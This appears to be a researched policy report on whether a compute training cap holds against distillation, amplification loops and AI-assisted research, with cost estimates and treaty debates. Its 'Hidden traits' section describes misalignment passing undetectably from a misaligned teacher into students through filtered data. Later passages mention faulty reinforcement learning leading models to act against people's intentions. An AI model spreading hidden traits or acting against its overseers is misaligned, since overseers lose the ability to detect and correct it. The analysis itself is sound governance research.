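The best-known models trained this way were distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had an intermediate version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct, readable answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on the data, without reinforcement learning.

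| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8% | 86.7% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 86.7% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
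| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 80.0% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The last row shows the 32-billion-weight model after DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of the teacher's answers. This version did worse than the distilled one on every test. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, but a developer who can already use a strong model doesn't have to pay that cost again.

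*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model can learn from far less data. The researchers collected about 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. When the researchers made the model reason longer by replacing its stop signal with "Wait", it scored 56.7%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%.

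Only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers were correct, which suggests that the student learned how to work through problems more than it learned particular solutions. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so most of the gain probably came from eliciting what Qwen had learned in pre-training. Compared with the selected thousand, a random thousand gave much worse results, and all 59,000 gave only slightly better ones.

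The teacher's quality also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other 32-billion-weight students, each trained on 17,000 examples. The student trained on R1's outputs scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, while the one trained on outputs from the weaker QwQ-32B-Preview scored 43.3%.

### On-policy distillation in 2026

Developers increasingly use a version of probability matching called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token. The grade is log p_T − log p_S. If the student in the earlier example wrote "Sydney", the grade would be log(0.08/0.30), or about −1.3, and training would make that word less likely. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, which it cannot get just by buying the teacher's answers.

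In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all 25 pairings of five teachers and five students from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They first trained the teachers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 14,800 maths problems, then tested the students on 6,300 others. With a teacher of its own size, every student scored within half a percentage point of what it reached when trained directly with reinforcement learning.

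Larger teachers helped the larger students. The 14-billion-weight student scored 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. The smallest student did best with a mid-sized teacher, scoring 40.8%, compared with 37.7% with the largest. Bao and colleagues ran each pairing once and reported the highest score during training, which probably inflates the results a little.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

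All these students had already gone through ordinary pre-training. A developer can also distil during pre-training, by training the student to match a teacher's probabilities on billions of tokens of ordinary text. Under a cap, this would help a developer building a new model from scratch.

Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do. In slightly condensed form it is

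L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's losses on fresh text, so lower is better. N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. As the student gets larger and trains on more text, the last term shrinks and its loss approaches the teacher's.

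The factor g depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. It grows as the teacher improves, and past some point it grows faster than L_T falls. Beyond that point, a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Bao and colleagues' smallest student shows the same pattern in on-policy distillation. In *KDFP* (2026), replacing a teacher of 2.8 billion weights with one of 6.9 billion did little to help a small student. The best teacher also depends on the training budget, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), so a student with more training may benefit from a different teacher.

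On the same budget, distillation beats ordinary training under two conditions:

- **The student's budget is limited.** With enough data, ordinary training catches up. The budget at which this happens rises with the student's size.
- **The teacher already exists or has other uses.** If a developer has to train a teacher for the sake of one student, ordinary training of the student alone gives a better result.

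A training cap favours distillation because the old models would already exist and the cap would limit how far ordinary training could catch up. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* advises regulators to assume that reusing a model can reduce the training compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten. At the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a tenfold reduction would make a distilled model comparable to an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

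That extrapolation is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that existing laws mostly cover smaller models or a single method. Also, the formula predicts how well a student models ordinary text, which is only loosely related to how well it reasons.

### The cost of training one student

Fine-tuning an existing model on a teacher's answers is much cheaper. Suppose a developer has 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each and trains a student of 32 billion weights on them in two passes. The student processes

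800,000 × 5,000 × 2 = 8 × 10^9 tokens.

At six operations per weight for each token, training takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The run's training compute is about 15% of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts requiring approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would finish the run in about a day.

The assumptions are slightly below DeepSeek's published figures. DeepSeek used 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens and made two to three passes over them, which gives 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-weight student. Its largest student, with 70 billion weights, would have taken 3.6 to 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A student trained on this data would need roughly 130 to 190 billion weights to reach the monitoring line.

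The rule of six operations leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. Busbridge and colleagues found this computation significant for small models that process long texts. But even if it doubled the highest estimate for the 32-billion-weight student, the total would be only half of the 10^22 FLOP line. Even at their full rated speed, the sixteen H100s in the s1 run would have performed only about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in 26 minutes, or 1/400 of the line.

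Making the data was also cheap. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours for it, or $10,000 at the company's assumed rental price, compared with about 142,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and its precursor.

The calculation omits the student's own pre-training, because DeepSeek started from models that others had already trained. After an agreement, developers could do the same with open-weight models released before it. A developer who started from scratch could use at most 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 32-billion-weight model on about 5 trillion tokens, and would need approval.

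### Which skills the student inherits

DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student reached 91% of its teacher's score on AIME 2024 and 87% on the science and programming tests. Smaller students had more uneven results. The 1.5-billion-weight student scored 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with the teacher's 97.3%, but got only about a quarter of the teacher's score in programming. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, the science test, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

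A student model also learns mainly what its training data covers. Maths and programming made up three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples, and most examples were a single question and answer. DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations, and the same presumably applies to students trained on that data.

Some evidence suggests that students' scores drop more than their teachers' on newer problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the teacher's score fell from 79.8% on AIME 2024 to 75% on AIME 2025, which appeared after its training. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-weight student averaged about 71% on the 2024 test and 57% on the 2025 test over repeated runs. The student's score therefore fell by about 14 points, compared with about 5 for the teacher. But the teacher's 2025 score comes from only 15 problems, and single runs of the student on the 2025 test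 ranged from 43% to 70%. Both tests are also the same kind of competition, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of tasks.

A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes. In small experiments, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students picked up a teacher's errors more readily than its correct predictions. The risk is greater when a student matches all of the teacher's probabilities than when a developer first removes the wrong answers, as DeepSeek did.

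### Hidden traits

A new model can pick up unwanted traits from a capped model's outputs even after developers remove the bad answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

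A more worrying trait also passed from teacher to student. Training on insecure code had made one teacher broadly misaligned, meaning it tended towards harmful behaviour. The researchers had it solve maths problems and kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. Students trained on these solutions still became misaligned. Neither people nor AI models could reliably find the trait in the data.

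A theorem in the same work partly explains this. If the student starts from the same weights the teacher had before acquiring its trait, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. Consistent with the requirement for shared starting weights, numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano in the experiments affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5.

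Tang and colleagues have since found that the effect can cross between models, though it is much weaker. They compared students whose teacher had a favourite animal with control students whose teacher had none.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
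| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the use of LoRA add-on weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises other work that traces it to the few points in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, copying just how often the teacher used each number preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

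Most of these experiments involve simple preferences. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, according to Nature Asia. Testing a student for the teacher's known trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire related traits instead.

DeepSeek's student models were built on Qwen and Llama models, so they probably inherited little from R1 in this way. The risk could grow under a long cap if developers kept using the same few open-weight models as both teachers and students. An inspector would be unlikely to notice this kind of inheritance by reading the training data.

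### Spreading a capability and raising the best one

All six of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on every test in the table when given a single attempt. Distillation therefore gave more people access to something close to the best capability available, without raising it. R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a powerful server, whereas a model with 7 billion can run on a good home computer. The s1 experiment copied some of the ability of a closed model, which Google could withdraw, into open weights that nobody can withdraw.

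How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. A weaker copy adds little to the danger that someone will build a superintelligence, which is the MIRI team's main concern. It adds more to the danger of misuse, because the people who run the copy can avoid the original service's monitoring and refusals.

A student can outscore its teacher if it uses more inference compute. With a majority vote among 64 answers, the 7-billion-weight student scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, above R1's 79.8% for one answer. But voting also raised R1's score, to 86.7%, and only the largest student matched that. Bao and colleagues' larger students surpassed smaller teachers, but that alone does not produce a model better than the best one already in use. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning,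 both of which a training cap would restrict.

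## Whether a capped model can produce a successor better than itself

Distillation by itself passes on what the teacher can already do. A developer could try to make the student better than the teacher by improving the teacher's answers before the student learns from them, then repeating the process.

1. An operator amplifies the frozen model, which means giving it more computation, tools or copies of itself. It might make a hundred attempts at each problem.
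2. A verifier checks the answers, and the operator discards those that fail.
3. A developer trains a student on the answers that pass, so that it can find in one attempt what the teacher needed a hundred to find.
4. The student becomes the teacher, and the loop starts again with harder problems.

The first two steps are inference, so a deployment-only permit allows them. The third is training, which a strict freeze forbids on the capped model's own weights. A partial freeze allows some training, and another developer may have permission to train a separate model. DeepSeek went through the first three steps once to produce R1's smaller students. The loop matters more when the student is as large as the teacher, because the next round can start from a more capable model.

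### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest success of this loop is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. As Toby Ord describes it in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, its network started with random weights. For any position, the network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and how likely the current player was to win. To amplify the network, a search procedure called it thousands of times per move to look ahead. Two copies played 25,000 games this way, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and each game's result. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the program repeated the cycle roughly 1,160 times in 40 days.

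After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Its final rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. The earlier version was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

Without search, the final network was rated 3,055. Training had therefore taught it to play like a professional without looking ahead, but it never learned everything that search could add. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's essay, progress stopped when the network could no longer get much better at predicting what the search would choose.

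Go suits the loop unusually well. The rules determine who won, so the verifier is never wrong. Every game has a winner, however weak the players are, so there is always a success to learn from. DeepMind could also use as much computation as it was willing to pay for. A language model under a training cap may lack all three advantages.

### Inference in deployment and inference in training

Thomas Anthony and colleagues discovered the same loop independently in 2017, as did Paul Christiano, who was working on AI safety. Ord calls it iterated distillation and amplification. With language models, a developer might start with a model such as GPT-4o and amplify it by having it reason at length, as OpenAI's o1 does. The developer would then train a successor to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of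 o1 to generate training data for its next reasoning model, o3, which would be one turn of the loop.

This is why Ord separates extra inference in deployment, which must be repeated for every improved answer, from extra inference during training, which is done once to improve the weights. Forethought's version of the essay gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27. In deployment, few questions would justify that expense. If a student could learn to match those answers with the usual amount of inference, every user would benefit, and the developer could then amplify the student.

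Ord does not predict that this will work. Many ways of using extra inference stop helping long before a 10,000-fold increase. The loop might also level off quickly, need a larger model at each step, or take years of engineering. In October 2025 Ord noted that no lab had been seen to use the loop successfully on language models.

Extra inference during training is also harder for outsiders to notice. It counts towards the training compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, but Ord points out that the resulting oversight begins only when the company puts the model on the European market. A company could complete several rounds before then.

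### A verifier more reliable than the teacher

In the s1 experiment, the student improved a great deal even though nearly half of its training answers were wrong. But its teacher was a stronger model, so the student could copy a better way of reasoning. A model that trains on its own answers has no new way of reasoning to copy, so the main thing it can learn is which of its attempts succeeded. That information has to come from the verifier.

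The verifier matters most on hard problems because a larger share of the answers it accepts there are wrong, and the student learns from those too.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in practice. Models wrote eight answers to each question, and a verifier checked each answer 16 times. Scores clearly improved as the training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gains then tapered off, and at 40,000 pairs scores fell on two of the tests, one of logic puzzles and one of maths questions about tables. The paper attributes this to repetition in the data and to the verifier's errors.

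Unreliable checking can also spoil the amplification step before training begins. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), models repeatedly criticised and rewrote their own answers without knowing which were correct. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 53.8% after two rounds and 50.9% after five. GPT-3.5's scores fluctuated without a trend.

Some researchers hope the verifier will improve along with the student. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a single model writes the problems, checks the data and teaches the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so a change has to persist over many training steps before it affects the next round. This filters out temporary errors but would not remove a mistake the model makes consistently, because the model would make the same mistake when checking the data.

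### Problems the teacher sometimes solves

Even a perfect verifier can only select from what the teacher produces. If the teacher never solves a certain kind of problem, the student gets no solutions to problems of that kind.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested the loop with a verifier that makes no mistakes. The model, Qwen3-4B, saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name, and had to write a program that also worked on further examples. The verifier ran each program to check whether it was correct. In each round, the model attempted new tasks and trained on its own correct programs.

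The model improved in both rounds, but by less in the second. Strozzi repeated the process four times and measured how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded. On the easier tasks, the average gain was 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

The table shows one of these runs. The figures for 8 and 64 attempts count a task as solved if any attempt was right.

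| Tasks | Model | One attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Original | 25.5% | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier | After two rounds | 38.0% | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Original | 22.5% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After two rounds | 33.0% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model does better than the original with a few attempts and worse with many, including at 64 attempts in all four runs. Training had made rare correct programs more common, but it had also made the model's attempts less varied. Whether the student surpasses its teacher therefore depends on the number of attempts. The student is better for everyday use, but the original model was better for a valuable problem on which someone would pay for 64 attempts and can check the results.

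Strozzi's findings come from two rounds of training with one small model on one type of task. They agree with Strozzi's summary of work by Yue and colleagues on reinforcement learning across several model families. The main counter-example Strozzi cites is ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks. They report that the trained model solved problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than any in the training data. Strozzi suggests that a few rounds of training on correct answers does not encourage exploration, whereas prolonged reinforcement learning may.

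*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports more success with a short loop. A model with 4 billion weights wrote its own tasks, and an interpreter (a program that runs code) labelled them. The original model answered none of the 889 exam questions correctly. Across three separate runs, the trained models averaged 34 correct answers after one round, 57 after two and 70 after three. All three runs improved in every round, but the average gain shrank each time, and the final score was only about 8%.

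The starting score of zero may also exaggerate the change. Strozzi found that task types the model seemed unable to do, based on a handful of examples, had success rates of 5% to 38% in a larger sample.

The training method made a large difference. When the model in *The Frontier Must Grow* trained on its own verified reasoning instead, it answered only 21 questions after three rounds. Two versions that also penalised wrong answers reached 4 and 12.

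A student can learn from answers supplied by an outside source even if the teacher never solves the task. Strozzi created each task from a hidden program, so a solution existed before the model tried, but kept these programs out of the training data. A developer who included them could teach the student solutions that the teacher would never find.

Hints can have a similar effect. *K-OPSD* (2026) trained three small vision models to read building drawings and gave them a hint whenever all their attempts at a question failed. The number of questions they solved without hints stayed between about 80 and 91 out of 121 in every round. The paper attributes the models' improvement to the questions with hints, which suggests that the loop could gain little more from what the models could do alone.

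### How many rounds fit under the limit

The loop also has to fit within the permitted compute. Suppose each round uses 4 billion tokens of accepted answers, as in the earlier example of 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens. The teacher is a model like DeepSeek-V3.1, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, at about two operations per weight. Writing the accepted answers takes

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

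If the verifier accepts only one answer in a hundred, the teacher has to write 400 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The student is the same size as the teacher and trains on the accepted answers twice. At six operations per weight for each token, this takes

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

The table shows how many complete rounds fit under the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, if the limit applies to the loop as a whole.

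| Answers accepted | Generation per round (FLOP) | Rounds, counting training only | Rounds, counting generation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 × 10^20 | 56 | 48 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 × 10^21 | 56 | 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 × 10^22 | 56 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10^23 | 56 | 0 |

Whether generation compute counts toward the training cap matters little for easy problems but a great deal for hard ones, and the student has the most to learn from hard ones. If only training compute counts, the developer can use much harder problems and still run the same number of rounds.

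The draft does not settle which column applies. Scher and colleagues include "iterative self-play" in their definition of a training run, which supports treating the loop as one run. In that case the developer would need approval by the sixth round, when training alone passes 10^22 FLOP. But a developer could argue that each round is a separate run of 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so no number of rounds would require approval.

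The number of rounds is a crude measure of what the loop can achieve, because a developer could fit in more rounds by using less data in each. AlphaGo Zero went through more than a thousand. The language model experiments above ran for two or three, with shrinking gains, so they provide little evidence about what 50 rounds would achieve.

Longer reinforcement learning, which ProRL suggests can add new abilities, might not fit within the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek used 142,000 GPU-hours to train R1 and its precursor. At the speed the MIRI team assumes for an H100, that is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the limit. DeepSeek's chips may have run less efficiently, which would lower the figure. More compute also does not guarantee a better model. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4, a thousand times the limit, and sees no sign that it improved performance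 much.

A developer could instead train a new model from scratch with up to 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher was trained with 10^25 FLOP, the student would have a tenth of its training compute. Regulators might allow for a tenfold compute saving when a developer reuses a model, but even that would only bring the student level with its teacher. To surpass the teacher, the student would also need the gains from amplification and checking.

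### Using capped models to improve training methods

A capped model can also help produce a better successor without writing any of the successor's training data. Researchers can use it to look for training algorithms that produce a more capable model with the same permitted compute.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because of this kind of progress. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, then in about four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They especially worry about a discovery that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, since it could arrive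 with little warning.

How much AI assistance would add depends on how well the research restrictions work. If they slowed progress to a tenth of its present rate, each permitted FLOP would become three times as productive over ten years, a gain that now takes one year. If AI doubled the pace of the remaining research, the ten-year gain would be ninefold. If the restrictions failed entirely, it would be about 59,000-fold even without AI assistance.

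AI assistance could also make the restrictions harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect verification to be easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. A model that supplied some of those skills would let more people do it. Scher and colleagues would also extend controls to inference once AI can substantially automate AI development.

As of October 2026, this did not seem to have happened at Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

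The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times*. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. The models helped researchers design networks, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults. He did not claim that this process ran without people.

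Both statements can be true if each advance takes more work than the last, since AI could then do much of the work while progress continues at its usual pace. The October report is better evidence about speed because it assesses the whole process, whereas an executive explaining a series of successful releases has a reason to emphasise the company's technology.

Both statements describe a company that could test its ideas in very large training runs. Under the MIRI draft, researchers could test new methods only in runs below 10^22 FLOP, and only if the research rules allowed it. A method that saves compute in a small run may save less in a large one. But the models assisting researchers could keep improving through better scaffolds and more inference, so a capped model might be considerably more useful to them after ten years than when the agreement began.

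## The case for and against regulating these routes

The argument for attaching conditions to a deployment-only permit has five steps.

1. A training cap exists to keep dangerous capabilities from appearing.
2. A model can become more capable after its training stops.
3. It can gain enough for this to matter.
4. No other rule in the agreement limits the gain.
5. The permit therefore has to limit it.

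Critics can challenge every step, and some of the challenges are strong.

### What the cap is meant to do

A cap may be meant only to buy time, in which case some later growth in capability does not defeat it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) defend a different limit on these grounds in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They grant that it leaves other routes open but think this makes it incomplete, not harmful. This is a good defence of a pause lasting a few months. It is weaker for the MIRI draft, which might have to hold for decades, long enough for small yearly gains to add up. Scher and colleagues also promise to halt dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications", which they can't do if current applications become unsafe.

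A critic could also argue that a frozen model does not become more capable, because better prompts and longer reasoning mostly bring out what the weights already contained. If so, states that let a model stay in use have arguably accepted the risk. But states can accept only the risks they know about, and tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Tools and scaffolds can also add abilities that the weights lack, and a cyberattack does the same harm whether the ability behind it was added or already there.

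### Gains that level off

The best objection to the third step is that gains from a fixed model taper off. Majority voting soon stops helping, better scaffolds did little for recent models on METR's tasks, and a model frozen in 2026 already has much of the benefit of earlier techniques from its training.

Gains from extra inference compute can be large before they taper off. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically replaces a factor of about 100 in training compute. For maths and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the inference compute replaces a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They caution that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure this. If the factor of 100 is right, a model trained at the MIRI draft's cap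 of 10^24 FLOP would, with enough extra inference compute, perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order.

The objection is therefore strong for general ability and for work that is hard to check, but weak for maths, programming and hacking, where a test can find the one success among many attempts. Hacking is the obvious danger among these.

### Who can afford heavy inference

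Heavy inference is expensive, which limits who can reach the highest performance. This cost may already restrict access to some extent, as a permit requirement would. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if good results come to depend on large amounts of inference, publishing a model's weights will matter somewhat less, and so will protecting closed weights from theft, because whoever gets the weights must still pay to run them. The first human-level models would also have less impact if each one cost a lot to run.

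The price does little to prevent superintelligence, though, because the companies and governments most able to build one are also the most able to pay. Nor does it do much against a criminal who needs to succeed only once, since AISI's largest hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average. Cost limits how many people can use a capability and how often, but it doesn't set a firm ceiling on the capability itself.

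### A lower cap with a safety margin

A simpler proposal is to leave use unregulated and lower the training cap until no plausible improvement in use could make a new model dangerous. Suppose a model is dangerous if it performs better than one trained with 10^24 FLOP, and better use is worth at most a 100-fold increase in training compute. A treaty that capped training at 10^22 FLOP would then keep new models safe however people used them.

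Inspectors would have one quantity to check and no reason to look at what users do. Scher and colleagues already lean toward this approach, since they recommend conservative thresholds.

Lowering the cap on new training to create a margin would still leave all existing models in use, including the most capable ones, whose further gains matter most. A treaty could apply a margin to closed models by licensing only those whose tested capabilities are well below dangerous levels, but it could not withdraw open weights.

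G is also hard to choose. It varies from task to task, and it would have to account for every scaffold engineers might invent while the agreement lasted. A large value would forbid many harmless new models, while a small one might become unsafe within a few years.

For new models, a margin still looks better than detailed conditions on use, because inspectors can enforce it with the same chip monitoring that enforces the cap. For old models, treaty negotiators have to choose between setting conditions on their use, withdrawing them and accepting the risk.

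### The dispute over compute thresholds

Scholars have had a version of this argument about existing laws, which use training compute to decide which models deserve attention. Machine learning researcher Sara Hooker opposes relying on such thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her as saying that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". They also quote legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objects that the EU's threshold rewards companies for staying below it without necessarily making their models safer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that lawmakers have largely assumed that larger pre-training runs are the path to more capable AI, at a time when companies are turning to reasoning at inference time.

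Pistillo and Villalobos accept much of the criticism but want to fix the thresholds. They propose that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They also want regulators to account for the compute developers save by reusing a model or enlarging a trained one, and they estimate that enlargement saves 20% to 76%. Finally, they want US and EU regulators to take inference compute into account.

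Inference compute is the hardest of these routes to measure. A developer sets the training compute before release, but operators choose how much inference compute to use for each question. A law would have to specify whether to count the default setting, the highest setting available, or the most any customer has ever used.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It tried to address these routes through the bill's definition of a "derivative" of such a model. The definition included a copy changed after training, even without fine-tuning, and a copy "combined with other software", which would plainly cover a model with a scaffold. The governor vetoed the bill, and in his veto message he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, or on a system's actual risks.

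Heim and Koessler take a middle position and would use training compute only as a first filter. A filter can miss later improvements without much harm if someone tests the models it selects and retests them when they change. This defence does not apply to the MIRI draft, which bans large training runs but has no second stage for old models.

Recent evidence supports the critics on one point, because a filter at 10^26 FLOP would have missed models that advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The MIRI draft's limit is 100 times lower, which leaves more room for error, but it would also need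 to fall as training methods improve.

### Capping perplexity

Late in 2026, AI companies began their own argument about limiting one part of development while leaving the rest free. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers set shared limits using perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. It is another way of expressing pre-training loss.

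Pachocki chose it because surprising new capabilities mostly emerge as models get better at this kind of prediction. He asks developers not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

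Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes shared measures but objects that pre-training loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures behind the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149. A perplexity cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

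Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token.

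Kaplan's last objection is the most relevant to a training cap. He argues that if companies are barred from improving pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A cap can therefore shift work to a method that is riskier as well as unregulated.

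Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. It compares 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a statistical model to separate the effect of perplexity from that of release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year. If the result also holds for closed models, which Ivanov doubts is safe to assume, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller still, because companies faced no cap on perplexity during those 18 months and so had less reason to concentrate on other ways to improve their models.

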